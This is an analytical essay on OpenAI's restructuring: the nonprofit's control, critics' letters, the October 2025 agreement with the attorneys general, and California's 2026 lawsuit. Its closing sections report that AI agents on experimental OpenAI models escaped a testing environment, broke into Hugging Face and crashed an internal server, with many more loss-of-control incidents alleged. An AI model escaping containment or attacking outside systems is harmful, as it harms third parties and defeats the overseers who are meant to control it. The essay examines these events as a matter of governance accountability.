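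OpenAI had all of these failings while the nonprofit was in charge, which suggests that the nonprofit's control had little effect. The signers addressed this problem in a footnote, arguing that if nobody is enforcing a commitment, the remedy is to enforce it. Hedley made the same point to Jones in *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI's nonprofit structure change* (2025), saying that if someone's behaviour is inconsistent with the law, "you don't change the law to match their behavior."

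The signers also expected OpenAI to cite competition with China. OpenAI had recently told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America in AI by 2030. The signers answered that OpenAI was not the only American company at the frontier, and that if the goal was for an American developer to be first, the nonprofit could give its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another company or to the government. They added that a profit-driven OpenAI might even harm American interests, pointing to Nvidia, which was lobbying for looser controls on chip exports to China.

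This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI itself must win. It is less convincing as a practical proposal, because the board would have to be willing to give a $300 billion company's resources to a competitor. Zingales replied more simply that "the Chinese were part of humanity, too." The charitable purpose does include them, but OpenAI said it was worried about an authoritarian government controlling the technology, and a charity meant to benefit humanity could reasonably share that worry.

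OpenAI addressed little of this in its public response to the letter. A spokesperson told Goldman that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and repeated the comparison with Anthropic and xAI, adding that those companies do not support a nonprofit.

### Keeping the nonprofit in charge, or starting again

The signers gave the attorneys general thirteen questions for OpenAI to answer. They asked what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised the safeguards to the Senate, and September 2024. They also asked who would own AGI and who would have any recourse if the PBC acted against humanity's interests. They urged the attorneys general to block the plan and preserve the safeguards.

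They did not think that would be enough, because the safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them. So they also asked that any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision be removed, that a majority of directors have no direct or indirect interest in the for-profit arm, and that the board have its own expertise, staff and budget. The officials, or an independent body they appointed, would oversee the changes. If OpenAI resisted, the officials would probably have to go to court. According to Walsh, a court can remove a "faithless fiduciary" from a charity.

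Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cited much the same evidence but wanted nearly the opposite. In *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, sent to both attorneys general on 17 December 2024, its co-president, Robert Weissman, argued that the for-profit arm had controlled the nonprofit since Altman's return in November 2023. He also argued that only one director had expertise in AI ethics and safety, and that Altman would be on both sides of any negotiation over the price. Weissman therefore wanted the officials to dissolve the nonprofit, let the company continue without it, and make the company pay a new, independent charity. He put the nonprofit's assets at well over $30 billion, and Public Citizen raised its estimate to nearly $100 billion in May 2025. A coalition of California nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also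 wanted independent charities to receive the assets, in its *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust* of 9 April 2025.

The choice between the two remedies depends mostly on whether the attorneys general could repair the board. If they could, the signers' remedy is better, because a charity needs control of OpenAI, not just money, to hold back a dangerous model. If they couldn't, Public Citizen's remedy is better, because the nonprofit would never use its control, while an independent charity could at least spend the money on the original purpose. The events of 2023 favour Public Citizen's diagnosis, but its 2024 remedy would have made the loss of control permanent, which is the danger that the Manhattan Project example illustrates.

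Public Citizen later proposed a remedy that partly meets this objection. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* of September 2025, Weissman called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp" and again asked the officials to dissolve it, but this time he wanted new charities to receive its controlling interest in the company as well as its money. These charities would be independent of Altman and his board, but they would still have to deal with the employees and suppliers who had forced the nonprofit to take him back.

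## The revised plan of May 2025 and the agreement with the attorneys general

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the April letter appeared, OpenAI gave up the most disputed part of its plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of the company. In OpenAI's announcement (2025), board chair Bret Taylor said the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The April letter may have strengthened their position, but neither account mentions it.

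The revised plan kept most of the December 2024 plan. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would still exchange its existing interest for a stake whose size OpenAI did not disclose. OpenAI also confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world with many AGI companies. This is a weak reason to remove them, because if competition keeps profits down, investors will never reach the caps and lose little by keeping them. The caps matter only if one company makes extraordinary profits, and OpenAI introduced them for that case.

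OpenAI had argued in April that it needed to end the nonprofit's control to raise money. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported two days after the announcement that the new structure seemed acceptable to key investors. According to Altman, SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion. So at least one very large investor would accept nonprofit control once the caps were removed.

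Lessig seems to have made no public comment of his own on the revised plan, but he signed another open letter, addressed to OpenAI and published on 4 August 2025. Encode (2025) listed him among more than 100 signers. They asked seven questions, including whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to put the mission first, what would happen to the profit caps, and whether it planned to commercialise AGI. They also complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom" (quoted in Futurism's *Demand and Deliver*). Lessig's signature suggests that the May announcement had not satisfied him, but the signers mainly demanded information, and the letter doesn't show which version of the plan he would have accepted.

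### Why control might not be enough

On 12 May, five people criticised the revised plan in more detail in a follow-up letter to the attorneys general, which Not For Private Gain (2025) published. Hedley, Whitmer and Dorff had backed the April letter. The other two were Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Nathan Calvin of Encode. Lessig was not one of the five. They wrote that the plan was possibly "a step in the right direction". Because OpenAI had given so few details, they examined what Delaware law would provide by default.

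Their main concern was the duty of the PBC's directors. The for-profit arm's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. But the PBC's directors would only have to balance the two, no matter who had appointed them, unless OpenAI wrote a stronger duty into the certificate of incorporation.

The five pointed out that if the nonprofit dismissed the PBC's directors for concluding that their duty required them to favour profit over the mission, the replacements would face the same circumstances under the same duty. They might have to make the same choice, even knowing that the nonprofit could dismiss them too.

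The example slightly overstates the problem, because a replacement who wanted to favour the mission could nearly always do so lawfully. But nothing would require it, and the five knew of no reported case of shareholders enforcing a PBC's public benefit since Delaware created the form more than a decade earlier.

They also argued that a controlling shareholder has much less power than a manager. As the for-profit arm's manager, the nonprofit's board could in principle decide itself whether to release a model. Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions that the directors propose. If the nonprofit objected to a release, it might have to replace the directors and hope the new ones acted in time. The five cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had not yet settled whether the nonprofit could dismiss directors.

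Bonta and Jennings, like the nonprofit, would lose authority. The five had warned in their April letter that the officials would have no direct authority over a PBC board's decision to put profit first, "short of criminal activity".

The five asked that the PBC's certificate include a primary duty to the mission and the Charter, and said Delaware law allows this. To enforce that duty, they wanted the nonprofit to keep at least the powers it had under the operating agreement, including the power to fire executives, or OpenAI to set up an equally strong and independent form of oversight.

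### OpenAI's reply of 15 May

Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It answered the California coalition's petition of 9 April, not the follow-up letter, but addressed some of the same issues. The lawyers promised that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". Major decisions, including any sale of the company or change to its mission, would also require the nonprofit's consent.

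That settled the question of dismissal, but the lawyers confirmed what the five had said about duties. They wrote that the PBC's directors "must balance three interests", only one of which was the mission. They presented this as an advantage because the company would be accountable to investors while the nonprofit's board oversaw it. They did not explain what would happen if the nonprofit's view of the mission conflicted with the balance its appointees had to strike.

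The lawyers compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose foundation controls the for-profit company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison is a fair answer to the petition's claim that OpenAI was violating its tax-exempt status, since it shows that a charity can pursue its purpose through a business. It is less helpful on the question of control, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its subsidiary and so has no outside shareholders to satisfy.

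OpenAI's lawyers also quoted the brief that Lessig had filed for the twelve former employees, which the judge had rejected two weeks earlier. In it, the former employees called the structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". The lawyers used this line to defend the 2019 reorganisation, although OpenAI had been trying to end that structure a month before.

### The October 2025 agreement

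OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Neither attorney general went to court. Jennings, who had hired her own lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis to examine the deal, said in a statement that she did not object. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, Bonta agreed not to object. Each made the decision conditional on a list of commitments, and the two lists largely overlap.

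The Foundation received about 26% of the PBC's ordinary shares, then worth about $130 billion, but its control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds those shares, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. It must also agree in writing before the PBC changes its mission, sells itself or creates other shares that can vote on directors.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by four of the follow-up letter's five writers, reported that a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the threshold counts all ordinary shares, they would need about 90% of the shares the Foundation doesn't own to remove a director against its wishes. The Foundation's protection would shrink if it sold shares or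 the PBC issued many new ones.

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This largely addresses the example of the dismissed director, because a replacement would have no duty to weigh profit on these issues. On all other issues, the directors must still balance the mission against those interests. The four writers regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The memorandum does not define "safety and security" precisely, so the rule's scope depends a good deal on how OpenAI interprets the phrase.

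A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees these decisions. The PBC had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, is barred from sitting on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. In this area the Foundation kept something close to a manager's power, because it can stop a release without replacing anyone.

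Bonta also obtained terms for monitoring the company:

- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Senior PBC managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a significant cut in its Class N rights, and Bonta can hire experts at its expense to review the change.

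The table compares the agreement with the six safeguards in the April letter.

| Safeguard | Result | Position since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Weakened | Applies only to safety and security issues |
| Leaders owe a duty to the purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Weakened | The Foundation's directors still owe it, but they no longer manage the business |
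| Profit caps, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Lost | The Foundation has shares and a right to more |
| A commitment to a majority-independent board | Survived | The PBC's board decides which of its members are independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost | The Foundation has only its powers over directors and safety, and Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI |
| The Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful project close to AGI, and assist it | Weakened | The PBC must publish the Charter and follow its principles, but its certificate does not contain the promise |

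In place of the caps, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation's stake implied that the company was worth about $500 billion, so if it issued no new shares, the warrant would take effect at a valuation of about $5 trillion. The old arrangement had reportedly given the nonprofit about 2% of the equity and everything above the caps. The new terms therefore leave the Foundation better off if OpenAI does moderately well, and probably worse off if it makes the enormous profits that the caps were meant to redirect. The four writers also worried that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed, which could bias its safety committee.

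They called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Both judgments seem fair. The attorneys general preserved the power that matters most in an emergency and gained specific promises to enforce. But the nonprofit already had that power, and it gave up many others.

### The two boards

The Foundation's power to dismiss the PBC's directors means little if the Foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves. When OpenAI restructured, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, and it gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who was not on the PBC's board.

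In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the Foundation's board alone. According to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, this meant that two of the eleven directors had no seat on the PBC's board, which "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Christiano's appointment also mattered because the four writers had asked in November 2025 for an independent director with relevant expertise, though the other nine directors can still outvote him and Kolter.

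The directors' financial ties are a further problem. The *Report Card* cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. It also reports that Altman's holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. Such interests make it harder to rely on the directors' own judgment of who is independent, though they do not prove that any decision was wrong.

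### The safety committee and the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence that the arrangement works came from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, where Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this in a September review of the agreement, but noted that the public still did not know when or why the committee had stepped in.

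The same review contrasted Kolter's account with testimony from Taylor, who chairs both boards. Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive, and the reviewers found no public evidence that it had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. A committee of part-time directors can refuse to approve a release when someone brings it the decision, but without staff it will struggle to discover problems that nobody reports.

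Those problems became public in July 2026. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the review, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

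These were decisions about safety and security, so the mission should have been the only consideration. The reviewers rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with that rule and with its duty to give the Foundation enough resources. "Potentially" is right because a bad decision doesn't show that anyone put profit first, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. If it hadn't, it couldn't have used its power to intervene.

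### The Foundation's money and its special shares

The Foundation has so far spent little of its wealth on grants. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put its holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant. A New York Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), ranked it as the largest charity in the United States. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, though it had held the new stake for only two months of that year. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That amount was about half of one percent of its stake in September, which the reviewers valued at close to $200 billion.

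The Foundation could sell shares to pay for more grants without losing control. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Class N shares would let it control the PBC's board even after selling its entire 26% stake. However, the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, and nine of its eleven members also answer to the PBC's shareholders. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the September reviewers asked it to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive the sale.

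### California's lawsuit

When Bonta accepted the restructuring, he said he had secured concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized". He described the agreement as the result of "extensive negotiations" in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which contains both remarks. On 16 November 2026 he sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

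Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported Bonta's allegation that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants a court to order changes in the company's practices and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that the company had strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

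In his complaint, Bonta describes that cooperation differently, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The October 2025 agreement entitled his office to regular meetings and "timely information", but it gave him no general right to inspect internal records. If his account is accurate, the monitoring terms did not get him the information he needed when something went wrong.

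Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses whether or not a charity controls them. The follow-up letter had therefore understated what an attorney general could do about a PBC without going through its nonprofit. But Bonta sued four months after the attack. The Foundation's directors had a duty to the mission while the tests were running, and a safety committee that knew about the warning signs could have pressed OpenAI to stop the tests.
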